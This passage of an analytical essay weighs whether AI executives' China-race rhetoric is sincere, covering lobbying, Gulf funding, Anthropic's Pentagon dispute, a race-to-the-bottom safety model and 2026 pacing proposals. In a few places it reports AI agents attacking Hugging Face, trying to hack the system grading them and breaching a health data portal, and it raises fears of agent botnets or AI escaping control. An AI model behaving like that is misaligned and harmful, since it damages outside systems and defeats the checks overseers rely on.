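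OpenAI's copyright argument is also weaker than its wording suggests. OpenAI wrote that if Chinese developers can use any data and American companies lose fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over". Chinese labs may well train on whatever they can find, but American companies could pay for licenses, which would raise their costs without cutting off their access to data. Anthropic paid authors $1.5 billion to settle the piracy case, less than 2% of what it raised when it went public. Licensing everything could cost far more, but OpenAI didn't estimate the price or how much it would reduce America's lead.

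OpenAI argued that state AI laws might help China because American states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. The difference in enforcement is probably real, but it also applies to taxes and labor law, so it can't by itself justify dropping a rule.

Anthropic's requests fit its China argument more closely. It wanted chip controls because it expected them to slow Chinese labs, and it wanted government testing partly because R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even when the questions were plainly malicious. It also said the government should require companies like itself to run such tests if the evidence showed critical risks. But it also urged the government to find every job in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it, which would be an enormous order for companies like Anthropic.

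Platformer counted one use of the word "safety" in each of OpenAI's and Google's submissions. OpenAI's contains at least three, though one is in the name of the AI Safety Institute and another in a request for "pro-growth" policies.

The companies kept to these positions after the White House published its plan in July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* praised the sections on electric power and testing but still asked for strict export controls, although the administration had just decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again. In October, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the White House that keeping America's lead in AI depended on chips, data, talent and energy, and asked it to help close the gap with China in new electricity supply.

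### Protection from cheap rivals

Export controls also protect American labs' sales, though less directly than a ban on Chinese models. A Chinese lab short of chips has to divide them between training its next model and serving customers, as Lin's team at Alibaba did, so it has less capacity to undercut Claude or ChatGPT abroad.

Meyer reported that OpenAI had suggested a global ban on Huawei chips and on some Chinese models. OpenAI's proposal on models was somewhat narrower, listing a ban on Chinese models that violate privacy or create security risks as a possible security requirement for data centers in top-tier countries. Customers of those data centers would still lose a cheap alternative to OpenAI. To support its warnings, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled", which went beyond the public evidence. A hedge fund had funded DeepSeek, and the state AI fund bought its small stake only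 in 2026.

When a policy would serve both security and a company's sales, the company's support for it doesn't show which matters more to it. Cases where the two conflict are more informative. OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter against restricting open-weight models, although restrictions would have hurt its cheapest competitors. That is evidence against a simple protectionist motive, but it also suggests that OpenAI's concern about Chinese models was not very firm. Anthropic has kept demanding chip controls that hurt its supplier Nvidia, which agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in it. Two months later, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He would probably have chosen a milder comparison if Anthropic's only concern were its next funding round.

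### Money and data centers in the Gulf

In May 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt group of data centers in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati company G42 would build it, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, and the Emirates would invest in Stargate's data centers in America. MGX, a state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi, had already invested in both OpenAI and Stargate.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had told the White House that top-tier countries should be those using AI "in ways that promote more freedoms for their citizens", and suggested that data centers abroad should not support missions for human rights violators. The United Arab Emirates bans political parties and has imprisoned dozens of its critics, so it fits neither standard well.

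The deal makes more sense in the commercial terms OpenAI used elsewhere in the same document. It counted the whole world except China and a few Chinese allies as the total market for AI, and the countries that prefer to build on "democratic rails" as the market America could serve. The Emirates can qualify as one of those countries.

OpenAI's best defense is that if American companies do not build in such countries, Chinese ones will. This is a reasonable concern about the Emirates, since G42 used Huawei equipment until it stopped under American pressure. But the same argument would justify a deal with almost any autocratic government that could turn to Huawei instead, so OpenAI would need to say which partners it would refuse.

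In March 2025, Anthropic warned the White House about such deals, saying that authoritarian governments were courting American AI companies with cheap energy and that developing or storing models in their countries could expose them to theft or coercion. That July, Wired obtained a message in which Amodei told his staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would enrich dictators. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes him as writing that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The American Bazaar, citing CNBC, adds that Anthropic had earlier declined Saudi money.

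Amodei thought the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of it. He still opposed building the largest data centers there. Accepting investment is different, because a shareholder with no vote can't seize a model. But he conceded that the hope of further investment could give Gulf governments some influence over the company. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested that September, and MGX followed in February 2026.

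The message is some of the best evidence of what Amodei believes, because he wrote it for colleagues and used the same moral terms as in his essays. If he were cynical, he would have had no need to agonize in front of his own staff, although he may have expected a leak. The message is also evidence of how much he would give up for his beliefs. Anthropic gave up a few hundred million dollars by barring Chinese-owned customers, but would not give up a share of $100 billion. His reason was that Anthropic had to keep up with competitors who would take the money, which is how people usually justify racing.

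### The Pentagon's demand

The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported in early 2026 that Anthropic had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million and that its partner Palantir offered Claude on classified networks. When the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, Anthropic refused only mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei's objection to the weapons was partly temporary, because he thought current models were too unreliable to control them.

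On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth labeled the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had used against firms tied to foreign adversaries. This threatened far more than the contract, because military contractors might have to stop using Claude in their Pentagon work, and cautious ones might drop it altogether.

Anthropic sued, and its finance chief told the court that the government's actions could reduce the company's 2026 revenue by hundreds of millions to several billion dollars. As the plaintiff, Anthropic had reason to give a high figure, but even the low end was more than the whole contract was worth. In late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

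The refusal also brought Anthropic new customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. By September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) could describe Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. But Amodei couldn't have counted on this in February, when he was risking a large part of his business and a lasting fight with the president, so his sacrifice should be measured by the risk he accepted then.

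The dispute is strong evidence that Amodei holds his own government to his limits, but weaker evidence about his view of China, since someone could object to domestic surveillance and still exaggerate a foreign threat. His limits also have gaps. Anthropic's partner Palantir helps US immigration authorities track down migrants, as The Decoder pointed out, and many of Amodei's readers would call that surveillance.

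OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's limits before he signed, and he said the agreement contained the same two limits. He soon conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and renegotiated it to add clearer protections against domestic surveillance. He may have signed to calm the dispute, but his company also gained from a competitor's punishment.

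### Lobbying and election money

Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Anthropic's spending more than quadrupled in a year. In 2024, the Center for AI Policy complained that Altman called for safety rules while OpenAI was new to Washington, then switched to asking for subsidies once the company could afford more lobbyists.

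Much larger sums went into elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates:

- Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. It wants a light federal standard in place of state AI laws.
- Meta had put $65 million into its own super PACs by early 2026, mainly for state elections.
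- Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards, chip export controls and, unless Congress passes something stronger, state AI laws.

Brockman donated his own money, not OpenAI's. His donations still put him on the opposite side from Anthropic over state laws, though both sides say they want to keep America ahead of China.

Some of the industry's advertising warns about China. Wired reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, was paying social media influencers to present Chinese AI as a threat. In Axios' *Inside the AI race*, an interview that Meta paid for, Meta's policy chief Joel Kaplan said that China would invest a trillion dollars in AI by 2030 and that policymakers had to "get it right" so American companies could compete. He gave no source in that answer. China's best-known trillion-scale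 announcement was in yuan, worth about a seventh as much, so he may have confused the currencies.

Leading the Future used a different message against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its ads attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which had contracts with immigration authorities. Democratic primary voters were more likely to care about deportations than about losing to China. But Lonsdale had helped found Palantir, so the group can hardly have objected to the company itself. Campaigns choose messages that persuade their audience, and China probably appears in so many of these messages partly because mentioning it persuades people in Washington.

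### Is the threat a pretext?

*The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, a left-wing opinion piece published by Common Dreams in autumn 2026, describes the China threat as merely a performance that helps executives and officials justify an unpopular industry. The article cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area. It also quotes the investor Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a nine-gigawatt data center in Utah despite residents' opposition. He told CNN that anyone who wanted China to take over democracy and free speech should just stop building data centers.

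O'Leary's remark is a good example of using China to avoid a local argument about land, water and electricity. But the article shows only that the threat is convenient to cite, not that it is false. Abiri makes the more careful argument that the case for deregulation has survived because it frees companies from oversight and gives politicians a simple story. This could explain why people keep making weak versions of the case, even if those who first made it were sincere.

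According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win rules that would hold back open models and limit competition, and David Sacks also accused it of fearmongering to influence regulators. Both critics have interests too, since LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist for years and Sacks is a technology investor. Strict rules could well favor Anthropic over smaller developers, but chip controls don't protect it from OpenAI or Google, its strongest competitors.

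In September 2026, when Amodei called for pacing, some readers took it as marketing for Anthropic's coming share sale. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that the product is powerful. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but thinks his concern comes second to his ambitions, because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Anthropic was then preparing to tell investors that it saw over $30 trillion in potential revenue.

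Karpf also argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. For instance, Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work inside each company. Karpf expects that either Anthropic's funders will pay these evaluators, or the evaluators will earn so much less than the staff around them that they eventually apply for jobs at the company they evaluate. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluation, though Amodei also wants binding federal tests.

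Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, responds to the charge of marketing by arguing that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it. Alberto is right about the dates. Abiri cites Amodei's Senate testimony of July 2023, which set out AI's dangers over the short, medium and long term. Amodei also asked Congress then to secure the AI supply chain and require tests of new models. Anthropic had released its first Claude model four months earlier and was already selling AI, so he did have a commercial interest when he testified, but the company's share sale was more than three years away.

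The training delay Amodei announced on November 30 is weaker evidence of conviction than it looks, because it came after the share sale and could no longer lower the sale price. But it could still lower the value of his own shares and let OpenAI get ahead. He had also told investors in September that he wanted to slow down, so they had fair warning.

### Leader by leader

Amodei almost certainly believes what he says about China. He has said it for years, to his staff as well as the public, and has accepted real losses for related principles. It is less certain that he would act on the belief if that threatened Anthropic's place at the frontier, and the Gulf investments suggest that he often would not.

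Altman probably believes that the United States should lead, though the evidence for this is weaker. In 2023 he asked Chinese researchers to help make AI safe, and he began framing AI as a contest between democracies and China as OpenAI's need for data centers grew. Since then he has counted an autocratic Gulf state on the democratic side and opposed restrictions on Chinese open models. His position has changed with OpenAI's interests often enough that it is reasonable to expect another change.

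Zuckerberg's private beliefs are harder to judge. He tried for years to bring Facebook to China, and Meta supported open models for other reasons before it presented them as a way to beat Chinese ones. It then closed its best model when Chinese competition was strongest. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) suggests the company returned to open models partly to regain momentum and reassure investors. Meta very probably chooses when to use the argument according to its commercial interests.

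There is too little evidence to say much about Hassabis's motives. He has seldom relied on the claim, and Google barely mentioned China in its submission. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, he and his co-founders got it to promise not to use their technology for military purposes. He published his case for democracies working together on national security in 2025, on the day Google dropped its own pledge about weapons. He may have changed his mind as the world became more dangerous, but the timing suited his employer.

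Huang's argument has always matched Nvidia's interest in selling more chips, so no one has seen what he would do if the two conflicted. He may sincerely believe that American sales weaken Huawei, but his actions so far would make just as much sense if he didn't.

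## Does the framing crowd out cooperation on safety?

The way company heads talk about China may affect how safely both countries build AI, whatever they privately believe. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe will take more risks to prevent it and will be slower to agree with that rival on limits. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents a mathematical model of the extra risk-taking.

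### How hostility makes a race more dangerous

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability varies a lot and mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

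A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams know nothing about their own or each other's capability, and both start at safety level s. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won half the time anyway, and it has now made those wins slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/2. Neither team has a reason to move once the gain equals the cost, which happens at

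s = μ/(2e)

with a maximum of 1. If μ and e are both 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If e falls to 0.6, safety rises to about 0.83 and the chance of disaster drops to about 17%. At an enmity of 0.5 or less, both teams take every precaution.

The size of this effect depends on what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster that the paper's formulas give for two teams when μ is 1:

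| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 17% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 58% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 48% |

Armstrong and colleagues found it surprising that information increases the danger. Today's labs can test each other's public models, so they are probably closer to the bottom row than the top. Lower enmity still helps there, but much less.

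The bottom row also contains the best support for Anthropic's position, since a large lead does let the leader be careful, as Amodei says. When both teams know where they stand, the second team can overtake the leader by taking fewer precautions, and will unless it would rather let the leader win. The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e without being overtaken, where Δ is its lead in capability and e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.25 ahead has a 75% chance of causing a disaster, while one that is 0.75 ahead has a 25% chance.

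By the same formula, however, halving enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. The follower's enmity is the one that matters here, because the follower decides whether to skimp on safety. The model gives every team the same e, but in practice it would depend on how much Beijing or DeepSeek minds an American victory. Amodei's entente strategy aims for military superiority and the spread of democracy, which gives them good reasons to mind. If a campaign for tighter controls doubled both the American lead and Chinese enmity, the leader would have no more room for safety than before.

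Nobody can measure μ or e for real labs, so the percentages only illustrate how the incentives work. Enmity also has sources other than rhetoric. If a Chinese victory would make dictatorship permanent, Americans have good reason to dread it, and telling them otherwise to make the race safer would be dishonest. The model implies only that dread makes a race more dangerous, whether or not it is justified.

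The problem can also arise without China, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are already five competitors in one country. With five ignorant teams, the formula becomes μ/(5e), so at an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster is 80%.

### Do words change what people will support?

The model does not show that speeches raise enmity. Survey experiments come closer to testing that, because researchers can describe the same situation differently to randomly chosen groups.

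In a 2013 study, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans and Britons about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. When they described the country as a democracy, support for a military strike was about 11 percentage points lower in the United States and 13 points lower in Britain. Calling a rival authoritarian therefore seems to make people more willing to use force against it. But most Americans already know that China isn't a democracy, so hearing it again from Altman or Amodei may change little.

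*Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times by the freelance policy adviser Falcucci, cites a more directly relevant study. It found that negative portrayals of adversaries make the public more resistant to cooperating with them against common threats. Falcucci concedes that the study was about the public rather than the leaders who negotiate, and that Amodei may be right about China and about export controls. He objects to putting the threat first when the aim is a partnership, and would rather start from what both sides stand to lose.

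Neither experiment tested how AI executives' speeches affect support for an AI agreement. A modest effect on public opinion is plausible, but even that would not show that the speeches stopped two governments from reaching a deal.

### What the governments agreed before 2026

The American and Chinese governments did cooperate to some extent as their rivalry intensified. In November 2023, a year after Washington imposed broad controls on chip exports to China, both countries joined 26 others and the European Union at a summit in Britain in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which recognized that the most capable AI could cause catastrophic harm. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies to test new models before release.

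American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for their first government talks on AI, but announced no agreement. Two months later, Beijing suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. On November 16, Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They provided no way to verify this, and neither gave up anything he was known to want. Still, they made the statement four months after Altman's op-ed and one month after Amodei proposed the entente strategy, so the new rhetoric had not ruled out such agreements.

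At the Paris summit of February 2025, China and about 60 other countries signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity because it had not treated AI's risks with enough urgency, and said in the same statement that democracies had to lead.

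The American refusal to sign the Paris statement is weak evidence that the company heads' framing crowds out cooperation on safety. A new administration hostile to international regulation had just taken office, and the statement contained so little about catastrophic risk that signing it would not have made AI much safer.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

In January 2026 Amodei dismissed stopping AI as hopeless. On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still rejected a halt but wanted developers to improve their models more slowly. Two things had changed his mind. Since about that summer AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the website Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that in six to 12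 months such a swarm could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful AI. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now learn a great deal from them. If slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities, he thought they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

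Amodei proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
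3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as this was possible and they could verify compliance.

He said that the steps didn't have to happen strictly in this order, but he placed a condition on the second that depends on China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes him as writing that "pacing within democracies will be limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian countries. If Americans slowed by more than that, he reasoned, Chinese projects would pull ahead, so he wanted to keep the lead as large as possible.

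The essay was harsh on China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's prediction that projects associated with the Communist Party would run the risks American companies were carefully avoiding and, if they got away with it, would be able to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones. To prevent this, Amodei repeated his calls for chip controls and for action against distillation and model theft (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*).

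His figures show why the third step matters. He wanted slowing down to provide an extra year or two, but in November he said that Chinese companies were rarely more than six to 12 months behind the leading American ones. If democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, they would gain a year at best and have no lead left afterward. Any more time would have to come from a longer lead or from China agreeing to slow down too.

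These two sources of time work against each other. Amodei expected his measures to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. A Chinese official who read that would see a plan to hold China back and then ask it to accept limits. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called it contradictory to seek cooperation on pacing while restricting China's chips and models. His remarks first appeared in the Global Times, and the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted them in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026).

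Amodei could answer that countries often negotiate with their rivals. Falcucci notes that Amodei's essay mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while each tried to stay ahead. But by then the two countries had roughly comparable forces and neither had to accept lasting inferiority, whereas Amodei wants to negotiate from a lead that is still growing.

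### Does the lead have to come first?

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organization GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be to feel comfortable slowing down. None had a clear answer. Tests have consistently put Chinese models months behind, but Americans keep finding other reasons to worry, such as a secret Chinese advantage or China's strengths outside frontier models. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

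That is a good criticism of Amodei's condition, because if nobody can say what would satisfy the condition, there will always be a reason to put off a slowdown. He could answer the criticism by stating how large a lead is enough. For example, he could commit to supporting a six-month slowdown whenever independent tests show a lead of nine months or more.

The condition may also rest on a mistake about how Chinese labs make progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they save effort by following American labs. They can distill American models, copy methods that American labs have already proved to work and pick up ideas that leak out. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would lose some of these advantages.

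Suppose Chinese labs gain six months of progress by following American ones. If American labs then tested each finished model for an extra six months before releasing it, Chinese labs would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. Limiting the compute that American labs use for research would shrink their lead more, but ChinaTalk doubts that the lead would disappear. This reasoning assumes that Chinese labs can't learn much from unreleased American models, which would be wrong if Chinese spies were good enough.

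If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could adopt quite strict safety rules without China's agreement, and hostile language would do less harm than critics fear. But American rules would not make a careless Chinese lab any safer. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI that escapes control, would threaten people inside and outside any coalition. The institute doubts that a group excluding much of the world could verify what others were doing or persuade them that its rules were legitimate.

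### Support from the labs, refusal from the governments

Amodei's competitors responded warmly. Altman said he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Hassabis also expressed support.

Many of their employees had already gone further on international cooperation. That summer, more than 1,300 people from across every American frontier company signed an open letter asking the government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research. Fist and Khan reported in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. The signatories asked for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and the passage Fist and Khan quote sets no condition about China.

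A harsh view of China evidently didn't prevent American companies from supporting one another, and it may have helped. OpenAI can more easily accept limits that also apply to Anthropic if both companies expect chip controls to keep Chinese labs from taking advantage. In the model's terms, a common adversary could lower the enmity among American teams while raising it between countries.

President Trump rejected the idea the day after the essay appeared. CoinGape's *China Slams Anthropic CEO’s AI Slowdown Plan as “Cold War Playbook”*, crediting Reuters, reports that he told journalists in Ireland, "Whoever wins AI wins." Alberto writes that Altman answered indirectly by suggesting that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize.

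Trump's answer shows how race framing can defeat a proposal from someone who uses it. Amodei had argued for two years that the country with the best AI might dominate the others. He added that America's lead would allow it to slow down, but a president can accept the first claim and ignore the second. This doesn't show that Trump got the idea from Amodei. Trump also presented himself as a sufficient safeguard, saying that a smart president was all AI needed, according to the New York Times headline that Rendall and colleagues cite. Someone who thinks that would see little need for outside evaluators, even without a Chinese rival.

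The Global Times, a state newspaper, called the plan a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto attributes the phrase to Xi himself, but CoinGape attributes it to the newspaper, which is more likely. An angry newspaper commentary commits the government to much less than a statement by its leader would. China's foreign ministry asked for an open and inclusive approach and an end to fear-mongering, which left open the possibility of talks.

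Chinese critics also questioned Amodei's motives. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with him, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. If Chinese officials share that suspicion, they may see even a sincere American warning about safety as a sales pitch or a trap.

### The September dialogue

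Within two weeks of these refusals, Trump and Xi met in Washington in late September and agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Beijing called it an important pathway for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

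For an AI incident channel between the US and China to work, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. He said the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and appoint technical staff to handle the reports. Triolo thought an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country was a likely trigger for a notification. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggested incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

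The best-known incidents so far have involved American agents. They include the attack on Hugging Face and, according to Australia, an OpenAI agent's breach of a government health data portal. If that pattern continues, Washington will have more to report than Beijing, and American companies may worry about revealing weaknesses to a competitor. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

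It is not clear whether the promised follow-up took place. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported on November 11 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had "begun that important work" by establishing the dialogue. He said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, but he named no meeting at which they had done so.

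Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. This partly supports Amodei's strategy, since a country that has given up hope of winning might prefer a deal. But Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could also make Beijing think it is running out of time to act.

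### The two essays of November 30

Neither government had agreed to slow anything down. On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders published separate proposals within hours of each other.

In his second essay, Amodei praised the incident hotline and repeated that the United States should seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls." Most of the essay dealt with American law. It set out five principles:

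- Companies would assess the risks of their most powerful models, including ones they use only internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test and audit those models.
- Embedded evaluators would check companies' practices.
- Speed limits would restrain AI that improves itself.
- An agency would hold back models that crossed capability thresholds without matching safeguards.

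In September he had also considered limiting the amount of compute that companies could use to improve their models. He now preferred thresholds because, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*, they reward a company for making a model safer. Parekh adds that the government could stop a training run as well as a release, which comes close to requiring a license to train.

Anthropic began with much less on its own. It promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on improving later ones. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the promise absurdly small. He imagined six more generations of Claude before AI reached a critical level, which would mean 84 days of waiting in total, and Anthropic can do other work during that time. Amodei called the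 wait an experiment and a small first step, and he was also delaying his next model by at least six weeks. Together these are still far short of the year or two he had asked for in September.

Amodei hopes that good practices will spread through what he calls a race to the top. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often become more interested in the practice. This could work well between San Francisco labs that want the same engineers. It is much less likely to influence DeepSeek, which recruits mainly in China. Anthropic has also barred Chinese-controlled customers, who might have put the same pressure on companies in China.

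In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman instead called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, because even an AI that shared human values might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with evidence that people could still monitor what their models were doing.

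The two men did not name China. They accepted that countries would keep competing, but wanted all developers to agree on standards so that careful ones would not lose out. OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other labs were taking comparable care. Both men wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and they asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment.

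This revives the idea of agreed limits from OpenAI's 2023 proposal, but without the international authority that would have backed them. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that Altman and Brockman gave governments no specific role and did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

They proposed to measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word in a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also calculates its scores on its own private code, so outsiders can't check them. With an agreed public text instead, researchers could test China's open-weight models without Beijing's permission, though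 not the models Chinese labs keep to themselves. Altman's proposal is easier to extend to China than Amodei's because it sets no political condition, but it is also easier to ignore because nobody would enforce it.

### Did the framing block a deal?

Critics think the company heads' talk of a race has made cooperation harder. Transformer argues that it is undermining international cooperation when the world most needs it, and quotes Samm Sacks of New America saying that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Trump's refusal and the Global Times' response fit this account. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports export controls, also thinks an aggressively adversarial framing makes a good outcome less likely.

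The timing gives less support to the idea that the framing crowds out cooperation. The two governments made their nuclear statement soon after Altman and Amodei sharpened their language in 2024, and agreed to the dialogue within two weeks of Amodei's warning about a "grave danger." The framing has not stopped them from talking. It could still have prevented something more ambitious, such as an agreement to limit training, but we can't tell from the record what they would have agreed to without it.

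Both governments might have refused such an agreement anyway. Trump wanted light regulation at home, and China's plans depend on spreading AI quickly through its economy. Verification is another obstacle. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that people often assess it wrongly. Even friendly governments would hesitate to limit a valuable technology without a reliable way to detect cheating.

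This explanation accounts for more of the record than the first, but it leaves out any part company heads had in forming the governments' views. Although officials had their own reasons to see AI as a contest, years of agreement from the people who build the technology probably made that view harder to question.

A third possibility is that hawks are better placed to make a deal. Richard Nixon built his career on opposing communism, then went to Beijing in 1972 and signed the first SALT agreements with Moscow the same year. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983 and signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles in 1987. In survey experiments published in 2019, Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans were more confident in a reconciliation with a foreign enemy when a hawkish leader pursued it.

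Only the person who makes the deal has that advantage, and Amodei can't make one. His views might give some political cover to Trump, or to a senator who wants to support an agreement without looking weak. But they don't make China more willing to agree, and Xi doesn't need an AI agreement the way earlier leaders needed deals with Nixon and Reagan. China was willing to receive Nixon largely because it feared the Soviet Union, and Mikhail Gorbachev negotiated with Reagan because he badly wanted to cut military spending.

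Some hawks would use trade threats to get China to agree to pace AI development. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington should be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. This is more realistic than hoping that China will accept inferiority for the sake of safety. But Beijing responded to years of chip controls by supporting its own chipmakers, and it might respond to a new threat in the same way.

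On present evidence, the framing has probably had little effect on whether the two governments talk, and more on how much restraint Americans will consider. Anyone who proposes slowing down now has to show that the US would keep its lead, and nobody has said how large that lead needs to be. Chinese leaders probably care more about the chip controls than about Amodei's wording, so softening the language might not achieve much with them unless policy changes too.

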